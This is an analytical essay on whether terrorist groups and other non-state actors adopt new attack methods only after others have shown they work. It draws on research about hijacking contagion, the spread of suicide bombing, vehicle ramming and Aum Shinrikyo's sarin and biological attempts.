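# Do non-state actors adopt advanced technologies only after others have proved them?

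## What does it mean to say that attackers wait for proof?

In writing on terrorism and crime, non-state actors are terrorist or insurgent groups, criminal organisations and individual attackers who act outside any government. They often leave a usable technology alone for years, and then several groups adopt it in quick succession. They may be waiting until somebody has shown that it works, or they may simply adopt it once it becomes cheap and easy to get, whether or not others have used it first. To predict adoption, an analyst would watch for the first visible success under the first explanation, and for changes in price and availability under the second.

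A method of attack can be available for decades without catching on, then spread quickly once a group has used it. Cars illustrate the first half of this pattern and aeroplanes the second. Motor vehicles had been within almost everybody's reach for decades when the terrorism scholar Adam Dolnik, in *Tactical and Technological Innovation in Terrorist Campaigns* (2006), listed driving into crowds among the methods that had never caught on widely. He found its rarity surprising. The Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP) carried out its first hijacking in July 1968, when a team of five seized an Israeli airliner and forced it to fly to Algeria. The group's hijackings over the next two years "launched a frenzy of contagion", according to Rasmussen and Hafez (2010) in *Terrorist Innovations in Weapons of Mass Effect*, the report of a workshop on how terrorists innovate. No obvious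 fall in price explains why hijacking took off in 1968.

### Availability, demonstration and the five dates

*Availability* is the point at which a group of ordinary means could obtain and operate a technology. Operating it is often harder than obtaining it. START's *More Bang for the Buck?*, a study from a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, concluded that terrorists need both the "hardware" and the "software" of a new technology before it can serve as a true weapon of mass destruction. Its panel of experts dated the two separately. For biological weapons, they expected materials and equipment to be within terrorists' reach by the end of 2010 and the expertise by 2014. A single date of availability is therefore a simplification, and when the two dates differ, the later one should be used.

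Part of the software is *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people gain through practice or personal teaching and that written instructions do not convey. Some tools partly make up for a lack of this knowledge. A tool's *uplift* is how much it increases its user's ability to cause harm, and enough uplift brings the date of availability forward.

A *demonstration* is a visible case in which a technology achieved the kind of result a would-be user wants. Hijackers in Latin America had diverted aircraft for non-political reasons before 1968, so the PFLP already knew that a few people could take control of a plane. Its own hijackings added evidence that this could serve a political purpose by forcing a distant quarrel onto the world's front pages. Attackers may also define success differently from everyone else. In *Responding to Terrorism Across the Technological Spectrum*, Hoffman (1994) argued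 that an attack that misses its target still succeeds for the group if it is daring enough to make headlines, and gave the Irish Republican Army's attempt to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984 as an example.

Who demonstrates the technology also matters. *Peer proof* comes from another non-state actor, *state proof* from a government and *civilian proof* from ordinary lawful users. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, describes a recent instance of state proof, in which a type of drone that first appeared in the war between Russia and Ukraine has since reached terrorist groups in the Sahel. Civilian proof is much more common, but attackers learn less from it. A hobbyist's drone shows that the machine flies, but not whether it is useful as a weapon.

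These terms make the two explanations testable. The *availability hypothesis* is that malicious use rises when a technology becomes obtainable, whether or not anyone has shown that it works for causing harm. The *demonstration hypothesis* is that malicious use stays rare until attackers see someone succeed, and then rises. A *first adopter* is a group that uses a technology before any peer has succeeded with it, and an *imitator* is a group that starts using it after a peer has succeeded. If a dozen groups try a technology and fail before anyone succeeds, all twelve are first adopters.

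Five dates make it possible to compare one case with another:

- when the technology was available;
- when a non-state actor first tried it;
- when a non-state actor first succeeded with it;
- when a second group took it up;
- when it was in common use.

If availability determines when attackers adopt a technology, attempts should begin soon after it becomes available and come from several groups that have no success to copy. If attackers wait for a demonstration, there should be almost no attempts before the first success, and a second group should follow soon after it.

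The letter bomb shows how patchy such a record can be. Dolnik puts the first confirmed case in 1895. In 1972 the IRA, the Palestinian group Black September and the PFLP-General Command (PFLP-GC, a breakaway from the PFLP) sent hundreds, and the numbers fell at the end of that year as abruptly as they had risen. Cost can hardly explain a 77-year delay or a surge that lasted a year. Dolnik calls the timing curious, but identifies no particular success that set off the surge either.

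The PFLP-GC also provides evidence against part of the demonstration hypothesis. In 1970 it bombed two airliners in flight with a device that Dolnik, 36 years later, still ranked among the most sophisticated that any terrorist organisation had invented. The device was effective but never became popular. This counts against the hypothesis's claim that use rises after a success, but doesn't affect its claim that little happens before one.

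### Cautious, clumsy or cornered

The belief that attackers wait for proof grows out of the older conservatism thesis, which holds that terrorists rarely innovate. Most specialists accepted this thesis before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Hoffman, then at the research organisation RAND, gave the best-known statement of it: "Radical in their politics, these groups are equally conservative in their operations". He wrote that they had relied on the gun and the bomb for more than a century. RAND's chronology of international terrorism held over 8,000 incidents since 1968, and only 52 showed any sign of a plot or attempt involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Bombings made up 46 per cent of attacks, hijackings 12 per cent and kidnappings 1 per cent, and these shares had barely changed in a quarter of a century. Hoffman argued that a terrorist organisation needs to succeed,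 so it prefers an assured, modest result to a bigger one that might fail.

That is close to a theory of waiting for proof, though the figures support it less than they seem to. Guns and simple bombs are familiar, but they are also easy to get. Hoffman observed that terrorists used a tactic less often the more complex it was, which the availability hypothesis would also predict. He also did not expect the caution to last. He thought that religious groups, loose circles of amateurs and increasingly skilled professionals might each abandon it, and he considered religious groups the most likely to use a weapon of mass destruction.

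Dolnik agrees that terrorists mostly emulate and adapt, and that the technologies they use are never completely new. In his thesis, he asks why a group would spend scarce resources on a weapon that few people know how to use, that might kill its makers and that might not work, when proven weapons are available. He says four things can trigger innovation: an ideology that demands it, competition with rival groups, government countermeasures, and the lucky acquisition of a person or a material. Most groups that face these pressures still choose an easier response, by changing targets or attacking more often. Those that innovate radically tend to have what he calls an expressive attachment to a weapon, a fascination with it that outweighs the poor odds. His theory therefore allows for first adopters, though they are rare.

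Martha Crenshaw, a political scientist who took part in the 2010 workshop, thinks the conservatism thesis defines innovation too narrowly. She also counts small adaptations and inventions that nobody copies, and gives the 11 September attacks as an example of the second. Much of this disagreement is about what "innovation" means. Crenshaw would call a group that improves a familiar bomb innovative, while Hoffman would call it conservative. Whether attackers wait for proof depends more narrowly on whether groups take up technologies that no peer has used successfully.

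By contrast, Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019), in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?*, think that violent groups start early and do badly at first. Their "adoption curve" has four stages and begins when a consumer technology becomes widely available. During early adoption, a group tries the technology and mostly fails. During iteration, manufacturers improve the product for their ordinary customers, which also helps the group. At breakthrough, the group's success rate climbs sharply. During competition, companies and governments develop countermeasures and the group tries to get round them.

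The curve is based on two cases, drones and social media. In *Terrorists and Technological Innovation*, Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020) begin their account of drones in 1994, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo crashed a remote-controlled helicopter. They place the breakthrough around 2014, when affordable, easily flown quadcopters arrived. They warn against dismissing the early failures, which they regard as part of a learning process. If they are right, attackers do not wait for proof, and observers who see only bungling misunderstand those failures.

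Both of the curve's cases ended in a breakthrough, so it cannot show how many early failures led nowhere. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues do say that the pattern is frequent but not universal, and that a first effort is sometimes a stunning success. Aum's crash and Islamic State's drones are also two decades apart and involve unconnected organisations, so it is quite possible that the manufacturers learned a great deal in between and the attackers learned little.

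One of their examples suggests that attackers wait for a demonstration. In October 2019 a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with home-made weapons, some of them partly 3D-printed, which jammed three times. He had written beforehand that one of his aims was to "prove the viability of improvised weapons". He was a first adopter who assumed that others were waiting for proof, and he meant to provide it.

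Brian Jackson, also of RAND, studied terrorist groups the way business scholars study firms, asking what lets an organisation absorb an unfamiliar technology. As Rasmussen and Hafez summarise his argument, groups innovate when security measures put pressure on them and when they are able to. That ability depends on money, a capacity to learn, awareness of what technology exists, openness to new ideas and tolerance of risk. (Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory also covers the organisational side of this.) Large, rich organisations should therefore lead in innovation. Jonathan Tucker, who edited a set of case studies on chemical and biological terrorism, expected the opposite because he thought innovation depends on entrepreneurial leaders, who are more common in small, new groups.

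A cautious group that needs to succeed ordinarily prefers proven methods, but it may try unproven ones when those stop working. Hoffman's own best example is the IRA, which spent years in a technical contest with British government scientists. Each time the scientists blocked one way of setting off its bombs, the group looked for another, on one occasion for five years. It had no peer to copy, and it had to choose between an unproven method and one that no longer worked.

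### A model with both motives in it

Each of these accounts allows for some groups that start unprompted and others that follow. A model from marketing puts both in one line. Frank Bass published it in 1969 to predict sales of durable consumer goods. The chance that a remaining non-adopter adopts now is

p + qF

where p is the rate of adoption without any example, q is the strength of imitation and F is the share of the population that has already adopted. At the start F is zero and only p operates. As adopters accumulate, qF grows and imitation takes over, until so few non-adopters remain that the number of new ones falls. Adoption peaks at time t = ln(q/p)/(p+q).

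Take q = 0.38 per year and compare two populations that differ only in p. With p = 0.03 the peak comes after about 6 years. With p = 0.001 it comes after about 16. The share that has adopted runs like this:

| Years since availability | p = 0.03 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 81% | 10% |
| 15 | 97% | 44% |
| 20 | over 99% | 84% |

In the right-hand column, hardly anybody adopts the technology in the first ten years, and about three quarters of the population adopt it in the next ten. This is the pattern that needs explaining, and it appears even though neither the technology nor the people changed. The numbers are illustrative, and real attackers may well have a different q, but the pattern does not depend on the exact values.

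The model also shows that a first example matters much more when p is small. Suppose there are 100 groups and p is 0.001. The chance that at least one adopts in a given year is about one in ten, so the average wait for a first adopter is about ten years, and a long period without one is weak evidence that none is coming. Once one group has adopted, F is 0.01 and each remaining group's annual chance of adopting rises from 0.1 to 0.48 per cent, nearly fivefold. If p is 0.03, a first adoption raises that chance only from 3 to 3.38 per cent, a change too small to notice.

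If p is exactly zero, F starts at zero and stays there, because no group ever has a peer to imitate. So if the proof has to come from a peer, the claim that non-state actors adopt technologies *only* after others have proved them cannot hold for all of them. It could still hold if "others" includes governments or civilians, because p covers everything that moves a group apart from its peers' example, including watching an army. It is still worth testing how small p is and what sort of group adopts without a peer's example.

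In the model, F counts all adopters, whether or not they succeeded, while the demonstration hypothesis is about successes that other people can see. The model also assumes that no group ever gives up a technology, as the senders of letter bombs did. It gives every group the same p and q, but Jackson and Frelinger (2007), in *Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, found significant differences between groups' technology strategies in a random sample of incidents. Gary Ackerman, who reviewed diffusion research for the 2010 workshop, cautions that formal models of this kind explain little beyond the rate of adoption and rest on assumptions that real cases seldom meet.

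### Why the two hypotheses are hard to separate

A plot of adoptions over time cannot show whether groups were waiting for proof. In a population where nobody imitates, each group's annual chance of adopting could still climb from 0.1 per cent to about 38 per cent because the technology keeps getting cheaper and simpler. If the climb followed the right schedule, the result would be identical to the right-hand column of the table. Ackerman describes the S-shaped curve, slow then fast then slow, as perhaps the most robust finding in research on innovation, but says that its causes are far more contested. Proposed causes include learning, falling uncertainty, the resources an innovation requires, and thresholds that differ from one adopter to the next.

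Outside the model, prices fall while examples accumulate. Wider adoption can make a product cheaper to make, and lower prices can lead more people to adopt it. Dass, writing about drones, says that terrorist groups often emulate what has worked for others, and that commercial availability has also lowered the barriers. He thinks later groups clearly copied Islamic State, but that it is unclear whether Islamic State copied anyone. Even copying may not show that a group was waiting for proof. Islamic State has sent drone trainers from the Middle East to its affiliate around Lake Chad, and such a visit provides both proof and tacit knowledge. The affiliate may already have believed in drones and lacked only someone to teach it.

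The most useful cases are therefore those in which only one factor changed. If attempts surge after a famous success while the price stays the same, that suggests the demonstration prompted them. Availability is the more likely explanation when several attempts occur soon after a technology goes on sale, with no earlier success to copy.

Reading cases in this way requires knowing about the failures, which are the least likely to be recorded. Ackerman cites research showing that adopters are readier to publicise an approach that went well than one that went badly, and notes that diffusion researchers have neglected innovations that did not spread. The workshop's experts asked for more work on those innovations. This gap biases the evidence towards the demonstration hypothesis. Suppose five groups try a technology, fail and tell nobody, then a sixth succeeds publicly and others imitate it.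 The full history fits the availability hypothesis, but observers see no attempts before the success, so what they see fits the demonstration hypothesis.

Dates have a similar problem, because "first" often means first detected, and careful writers qualify the word. Dolnik refers to the first *confirmed* letter bomb, and Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues to the first *known* case of Islamic State successfully using a drone as a weapon, in October 2016. A first date taken from the public record is best read as the latest that the event can have happened. If an earlier attempt went unnoticed, the wait between availability and first use looks longer than it was. A famous success can also make the rise afterwards look steeper than it was, because police and journalists start looking for the technology and find uses they would earlier have missed. Statistics offer limited help here. *Measuring Tactical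 Innovation in Terrorist Attacks* describes the empirical data on terrorist innovation as scarce.

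## Does a successful attack lead others to copy it?

Aircraft hijacking provides some of the best evidence on copying because aviation authorities usually have records of failed attempts, whereas a bomb-maker who gives up may leave no trace. Researchers can therefore compare what happened after successful hijackings with what happened after failed ones.

### Hijackings that worked and hijackings that failed

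In *The Contagiousness of Aircraft Hijacking* (1986), Robert Holden used a mathematical model in which each hijacking could raise the rate of later attempts, and applied it to hijackings in the United States from 1968 to 1972. He separated hijackers who only wanted transport, usually to Cuba, from those who made other demands, such as a ransom. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) summarises his results. Each successful transport hijacking led to an average of 0.75 further attempts of the same kind, with a median delay of 60 days. Each successful extortion led to two, with a median delay of 44 days. Failed attempts and hijackings abroad had no such effect.

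Holden estimates that copies made up 53 per cent of transport attempts and 85 per cent of extortion attempts. Dividing these shares by the average number of copies per successful attempt gives implied success rates of about 71 per cent for transport (0.53/0.75) and about 43 per cent for extortion (0.85/2). The extortion rate is close to 50 per cent. Above that level, each extortion attempt would on average have produced more than one other, and the numbers would have kept growing until something else stopped them.

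Comparing what happened after successful and failed hijackings is the closest thing to a direct test of the demonstration hypothesis, because ticket prices, the number of flights and the checks at the gate hardly change over a few months. If people hijacked planes simply because they could, attempts should have been as common after a failure as after a success. Newspapers reported failed hijackings too, so readers could have got the idea from either, but only a success gave them evidence that the method worked. Most of these hijackers also wanted something other than attention, such as passage to Cuba, which makes it easier to separate the effect of success from that of publicity.

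Holden's study is still not an experiment. If airport security was lax for a month, more hijackings would succeed and more people would be tempted to try, so the successes would seem to cause the later attempts. Successful hijackings probably also received more coverage. In November 1971 a man calling himself D.B. Cooper extorted $200,000 from an American airline, parachuted out and vanished. Dugan and colleagues link the rash of ransom hijackings that followed to his widely publicised success. Cooper both showed that the scheme could work and made it famous, and a count of later attempts can't show which mattered more. Hijacking was also well known by 1968, so Holden's results show how success speeds up the use of an existing method, but they are much weaker evidence about whether anyone would have started without an example.

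Dugan and colleagues tested the idea on a longer record. They collected data on 1,101 attempted hijackings worldwide and analysed 826 of them, from 1947 to 1985, in detail. They used the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) definition of success, under which the hijackers must take control, reach their destination and escape immediate arrest or death on landing. Their statistical model estimates how soon the next attempt will come, given the circumstances of the last one, including "success density". This is the share of the last three attempts that succeeded, divided by the time those three attempts spanned, so it is high after three successes in quick succession and zero after three failures.

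The next hijacking attempt came sooner after a run of quick successes. This effect was statistically significant in the full sample, for flights from outside the United States and for non-terrorist hijackers. It was not significant for terrorists or for flights from American airports, where Holden had found his effect. It was also small. Based on the units that Dugan and colleagues give, three successes within ten days would have raised the rate of new attempts by about 8 per cent compared with three failures, whereas the airport security measures of early 1973 cut the rate by about 61 per cent.

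Timing may explain why the effect Holden found looks so much larger. Holden found that imitators typically took six to nine weeks to act, but the later model measures only the time until the next attempt. In 1970 there were 64 attempts on flights outside the United States alone, more than one a week. Several other hijackings would have happened before the imitator acted, so the model would not have captured the imitator's link to the original success.

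Dugan and colleagues also conclude that attempts in general, whatever their outcome, did not encourage more attempts, and that a short gap between the last two made another less likely. Their table seems to show the opposite. It gives a negative coefficient for the number of days since the previous attempt, which ordinarily means that a shorter gap raises the rate. If so, hijackings clustered whether or not they succeeded, and the contrast between success and failure is weaker than they suggest. But clustering alone is poor evidence of copying, since a political crisis can also produce several hijackings in a month.

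The result for terrorists is the most relevant here and the hardest to interpret. Across 123 terrorist hijackings, the estimated effect of success density was zero. The sample is small, and chance could account for the difference between terrorists and other hijackers, judging by the rounded figures in the table. The definition of success also suits a fugitive better than a political group. Dugan and colleagues point out that it would classify the hijackings of 11 September 2001 as failures. If terrorists copied attacks they considered successful, this measure would not show it.

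Both imitation and deterrence could explain why the wave ended. Hijackings of flights from American airports peaked at 39 in 1969 and fell to two in 1973. Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976*, links the decline to a higher risk of capture and longer sentences. He estimates that without compulsory screening, and with the 1972 odds of capture, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings over the next four years than the 11 that occurred. But screening also left fewer successes to copy. Dugan and colleagues estimate that the 1973 measures cut the chance that a hijacking from an American airport would succeed from 30 to 5 per cent. If hijackers copy successes, that drop would also have prevented some later attempts.

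### Which groups took up suicide attacks

Researchers studying suicide attacks have mostly compared groups. The method needs little money and no advanced technology, and a state, Japan, had in a sense demonstrated it with kamikaze pilots in 1944 and 1945. The pilots sank between 34 and 70 ships, and almost 5,000 of them died. Few military historians regard that as a success, and the kamikazes don't appear to have inspired later terrorists. The modern era of suicide attacks began in the early 1980s with Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shiite group. Its bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut in October 1983 killed more than 200 Americans and made the tactic internationally notorious.

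Horowitz (2010), in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, asked why most terrorist groups never adopted suicide attacks. From a list of 823 groups active between 1968 and 2006, he kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. Only 41 of them had used suicide attacks. Under his adoption-capacity theory, an innovation's spread depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. A suicide attack costs about $150 by the estimate he cites, but a group must recruit and train differently and accept the loss of its own members. Horowitz expected older groups to find this harder because they have settled routines and more people able to block a change.

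His results fit that expectation for religious groups, nearly all of them Islamic. In his model, these groups have a 50 to 60 per cent probability of adopting when they are up to five years old, 27 per cent at 15 years and 15 per cent at 22. For non-religious groups, the probability never exceeds 7.5 per cent, and age makes no significant difference.

Fatah, the leading faction of the Palestine Liberation Organization, is one of Horowitz's main examples. It adopted suicide attacks only in the uprising that began in 2000, almost two decades after Hezbollah and years after its rivals Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In a 2008 essay for the American think tank FPRI, Horowitz explained that Fatah's members had earned their standing through hijackings, kidnappings and remote attacks, which made a different method hard for the organisation to accept. Nearby groups had demonstrated suicide attacks throughout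 the 1990s, so a lack of proof doesn't explain Fatah's delay.

Horowitz also found that a strong link to al-Qaeda multiplied a group's odds of adopting by about six, and that nearly every adopter was connected, directly or indirectly, to an earlier one. Al-Qaeda had learned from Hezbollah. In the 1990s, when Osama bin Laden wanted the group to carry out a major attack, he sent commanders and operatives to Hezbollah despite the two groups' deep theological differences. He reportedly told them to study the 1983 barracks bombing. Al-Qaeda used what they learned in the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa.

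Bin Laden chose Hezbollah because of what it had achieved, so the demonstration influenced his choice of method and teacher. But the barracks bombing had been world news for more than a decade, and he didn't need to send operatives to learn that it had worked. He sent them to acquire tacit knowledge. This complicates the statistical result, because some groups may have looked for a teacher only after deciding to adopt the method. Horowitz acknowledges this and replies that their need for help shows that the knowledge was hard to get. His reply defends his theory well, but it defends the demonstration hypothesis less well.

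The pace of adoption doesn't suggest a rush after one decisive success either. By Horowitz's dates, about a dozen groups took up suicide attacks in the two decades to 2001, and more than twice as many did in the next five years. Part of this increase may be the slow start and later acceleration typical of the Bass model. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq also began in those years, and gave new groups a reason to fight and powerful armies to fight against. The spread continued after Horowitz's data end. *Are Suicide Bombings Really Unique?*, a study of attacks from 1980 to 2015, found that more groups in more countries used the tactic in 2015 than ever before.

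### Did the groups copy success?

Pape (2003), in *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, argues most directly that successful attacks led others to copy them. He compiled a list of 187 suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001 and concluded that they had become more common "largely because terrorists have learned that it pays". The number rose from 31 in the 1980s to 104 in the 1990s, while terrorist incidents of all kinds fell from 666 in 1987 to 274 in 1998. Of 11 completed campaigns, six coincided with concessions to the attackers' cause. After the Beirut bombing, for example, the United States withdrew its troops, and Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that it could not risk another suicide attack on the Marines.

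Pape looks most closely at Hamas. Israel had agreed to leave Gaza by April 1994 but was missing its deadlines. Hamas carried out two suicide attacks that month, and five days after the second the Israeli parliament voted to withdraw. Hamas leaders and some Israeli observers credited the violence for the withdrawal. The demonstration hypothesis depends on what would-be attackers believe, so it matters little that Israel might have left at about the same time anyway. Pape's evidence that Hamas's leaders believed the attacks had worked is fairly strong.

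It is less clear whether this belief persuaded new groups to start. Hamas was learning from its own campaign, which helps explain why it continued. Horowitz objects that Pape studied only groups that had used suicide attacks, so he could not examine why others never tried them, though they were equally aware of the supposed successes. Horowitz's best-known examples are the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA. A test like Holden's would compare how many groups adopted the tactic after the six campaigns that brought concessions with how many did so after the five that didn't. The count of six is itself generous, because it includes Israel's release of Hamas's spiritual leader in 1997, and Pape accepts that Hamas seems to have credited American and Jordanian pressure for that. *The Rise and Spread of Suicide Bombing* (2015), a review of the research, concludes that it is unclear whether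 such campaigns make groups more likely to reach their goals.

Gilli and Gilli (2014) argue in *The spread of military innovations* that tactical need explains the adoption of suicide attacks better than a group's age or a general lesson that such attacks work. In their view, groups turn to suicide attacks when the enemy's army is too strong for ordinary methods. They measured this strength by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers and found that groups facing more mechanised armies were more likely to adopt suicide attacks.

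They also criticized Horowitz's measure of age, which is 2006 minus the year in which a group began. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed a year later therefore counts as 23 years old. The measure records when a group was founded, and 18 of the 41 adopters were founded after 11 September 2001. This criticism weakens adoption-capacity theory but is easier to reconcile with imitation, because founding dates may predict adoption if later groups had more examples to learn from. Gilli and Gilli (2015) point out in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz* that a group active from 1977 to 1987 would have seen very few suicide attacks, while one active from 1987 to 1997 would have lived through the campaigns of Hamas and the Tamil Tigers, a Sri Lankan separatist group.

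Horowitz replied that his theory mainly predicts a difference between groups founded before and after 1981, when the tactic first appeared, and he offered a new measure of age. He also objected to using armoured vehicles to measure the enemy's strength, because they have little to do with the usual stationary targets and the data on them end in 2001. Gilli and Gilli answered that about 77 per cent of suicide attacks had struck security or political targets, which are generally well protected, and that no better measure was available. When they included their measure, Horowitz's age variable was no longer significant in seven of nine versions of the analysis. Horowitz is right that armoured vehicles are a crude measure, but his own measure has a more serious flaw, because it can't distinguish a flexible young group from one that formed late enough to have seen others use the tactic.

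Tactical need may explain which groups adopted suicide attacks after Hezbollah's example, but it doesn't explain why they hadn't done so earlier. Gilli and Gilli repeated their test with figures from 1981, before the tactic had spread, to rule out the possibility that suicide attacks had caused armies to buy more armour. Their result held, so the strong armies that supposedly created the need were already there.

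A cultural explanation has the same limitation. Robert Braun and Michael Genkin argued in 2014 that the tactic spreads to groups whose culture it suits. They expected recruits to be easier to find in collectivist societies, which put the group before the individual, and the public there to object less to self-sacrifice. They found a strong correlation between collectivism and adoption. But cultures change slowly, so collectivism can hardly explain why the tactic started suddenly in the early 1980s. It may instead affect whether a group copies the tactic after seeing others use it.

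### Cars, which everybody already had

Technology plays almost no part in the spread of vehicle-ramming. Dolnik found the method surprisingly rare in 2006. By 2016 it was the deadliest form of terrorism in the West, with 99 deaths that year, just over half of the total, although cars had not become any easier to get. For *‘I did my bit’*, Miller and Hayward (2019) compiled a database of about 120 rammings between 1999 and 2017 from two terrorism databases and their own news searches. They found scattered incidents until 2014, then a wave in Israel and the West Bank that peaked in 2015, and a second in Europe and North America. For 2017 they counted 32 attacks in Western cities and 10 in Jerusalem and the West Bank.

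They find two common explanations inadequate. The first is propaganda. Al-Qaeda's online magazine encouraged the method in 2010, but more than four years passed before the first high-profile attacks in Western cities. Islamic State's magazine promoted it in November 2016, four months after a lorry driver had killed more than 80 people in Nice, so its editors were apparently following the trend themselves. The second explanation is that better security at airports and other traditional targets pushed attackers towards simpler methods. But that security had been increasing since the 1970s, so it can't easily explain a surge in 2015.

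Miller and Hayward therefore explain the spread of vehicle attacks by imitation. They draw on Gabriel Tarde, a French social theorist of the late nineteenth century who held that people absorb ideas and behaviour from one another, and that newspapers let them do so without meeting. They think news and social media now spread a form of attack much as they spread an online craze. Jihadists, anti-Muslim extremists and people with no political cause all used the same method within a few years, which supports this view. Miller and Hayward also cite a separate study of 62 rammings in Israel and the West Bank, which found that terrorist organisations had carried out none of them and that only 14.5 per cent of the attackers had previously taken part in terrorism. The two researchers expected the wave to fade and another kind of attack to replace it, according to the University of Kent's *Rise in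 vehicle attacks a ‘social virus’ spread by media networks*.

Their data show a wave of rammings, but they can't show that imitation caused it. Part of the rise may come from closer reporting after the Nice attack. The database also doesn't allow a comparison like Holden's. The Nice attack was exceptionally deadly and well publicised, so an imitator could have been responding to the death toll or to the publicity. Separating the two would require failed rammings that received heavy coverage and deadly ones that received little, but almost no deadly rammings receive little coverage.

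The earlier incidents suggest that a demonstration alone was not enough to set off a wave of similar attacks. Palestinians and Israeli settlers had both carried out rammings by 2001, and in 2006 a man drove into a crowd at the University of North Carolina, injuring nine people. Attackers could already see from these cases that the method worked, but no wave followed for years. Repetition and coverage may have mattered more than the first successful attack.

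This kind of copying requires little contact, as the attack that gave Miller and Hayward their title shows. In June 2017 Darren Osborne drove a van into Muslim worshippers near a mosque in north London. He said he was taking revenge for an attack sixteen days earlier, when Islamic State supporters had driven a van into pedestrians on London Bridge. Al-Qaeda had sent people to Hezbollah, a group it disagreed with, to learn a difficult method, but Osborne needed only the news to copy an easy one from people he hated.

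## Why did Aum Shinrikyo try weapons no other group had proved?

In 1990 Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried to kill large numbers of people in and around Tokyo with a biological toxin. As far as anyone knows, no other group had attempted this, so Aum had no example to copy, unlike most suicide bombers and most of the drivers who rammed crowds. Its biological weapons never worked, but it made the nerve agent sarin and used it to kill people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Muir (1999), in *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, calls the Tokyo attack the first use of such a weapon by a non-state group, but the Matsumoto attack came nine months earlier.

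The fullest account of the cult's decisions comes from a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its evidence includes interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row (CNAS, 2011). Philipp Bleek, who worked on the study's early stages, summarised its findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. He explains that nobody seems to have questioned these people in detail about biological weapons before, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemicals that had killed people. The man who ran the biological programme refused to be interviewed, so the account of it depends on what his colleagues remembered more than a decade later.

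### How the cult came to want such weapons

Shoko Asahara founded Aum as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005) says it may also have had some 35,000 followers in Russia. A US Senate inquiry put its resources at more than $1 billion, though other estimates start at $300 million. Aum recruited more than 300 scientists by promising them money, laboratories and original research. RAND judges that many of them had gone to good universities but were not leaders in their fields.

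Asahara was predicting an apocalypse as early as 1985. At first he taught that he and his followers could prevent it, then that it was inevitable and only they would survive, and finally that they should bring it about.

The parliamentary election of 1990, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes, seems to explain why it turned against the public at large. It does not explain why the cult became violent, because members were already killing people by then. In late 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. Early the next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave. Some months later they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

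While planning the lawyer's murder, Asahara had asked his disciples what the most potent poison was, and one of them answered botulinum. They killed the lawyer by other means, but after the election Asahara ordered them to obtain the toxin. Nothing in Bleek's account suggests that anyone asked whether it had ever worked as a weapon.

### Five years of attacks

In early 1990 cult members released what they hoped was botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves to it, and the police noticed nothing. That autumn the police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult thought a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.

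Aum began again in 1992, this time with anthrax, apparently on Asahara's whim. Its releases in Tokyo in 1993 may have killed some birds and pets but harmed no people. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples that nobody tested until after the subway attack two years later. After the anthrax releases, the cult went back to botulinum toxin and failed again.

Its first attempts with sarin also failed, when members twice tried to assassinate the leader of Soka Gakkai, a much larger Buddhist movement, in late 1993 or early 1994. On 27 June 1994 they attacked a neighbourhood in Matsumoto. Their targets were three judges who were hearing a case against the cult, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* (2018). The judges survived, but the attack killed eight people, one of whom died 14 years later, and injured about 500. The police did not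 connect the attack with Aum.

On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on several Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Thirteen people had died by the end of 1996, and a fourteenth, bedridden with brain damage, died in March 2020. Counts of the injured range from about 1,000 to more than 5,000, apparently because the higher figures include everyone the hospitals took in. Members also confessed to killing a man in Osaka in December 1994 with VX, another nerve agent, although Bleek describes all the assassination attempts with agents other than sarin as failures. In all, the cult's chemical weapons caused 23 known deaths, about a tenth of the number who died in Hezbollah's bombing of the Beirut barracks.

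For nerve agents, the five dates are:

- *Available:* uncertain. Sarin has existed since 1938, but a group of ordinary means may still have been unable to make it in 1995.
- *First tried by a non-state actor:* late 1993 or early 1994, by Aum.
- *First successful:* 27 June 1994, at Matsumoto.
- *Taken up by a second group:* no clear case of another group making and using one.
- *In common use:* never.

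The first date is hard to determine because Aum was a very unusual group. The materials and equipment were on the open market by the early 1990s, but few other groups could have paid for an attempt on this scale or staffed it with trained chemists.

### What proof did Aum have?

Governments had already shown that nerve agents kill. German scientists formulated sarin in 1938, as Japan Today's *How close did the Aum cult come to getting a nuclear bomb?* (2025) recounts, and Iraq used nerve agents in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Aum therefore had recent proof from states but none from other non-state actors, which had never succeeded with a nerve agent. The nearest precedents were much less ambitious. The Tamil Tigers had used chlorine against a Sri Lankan army base in 1990, and a religious commune in Oregon had made hundreds of people ill in 1984 by contaminating restaurant food with bacteria.

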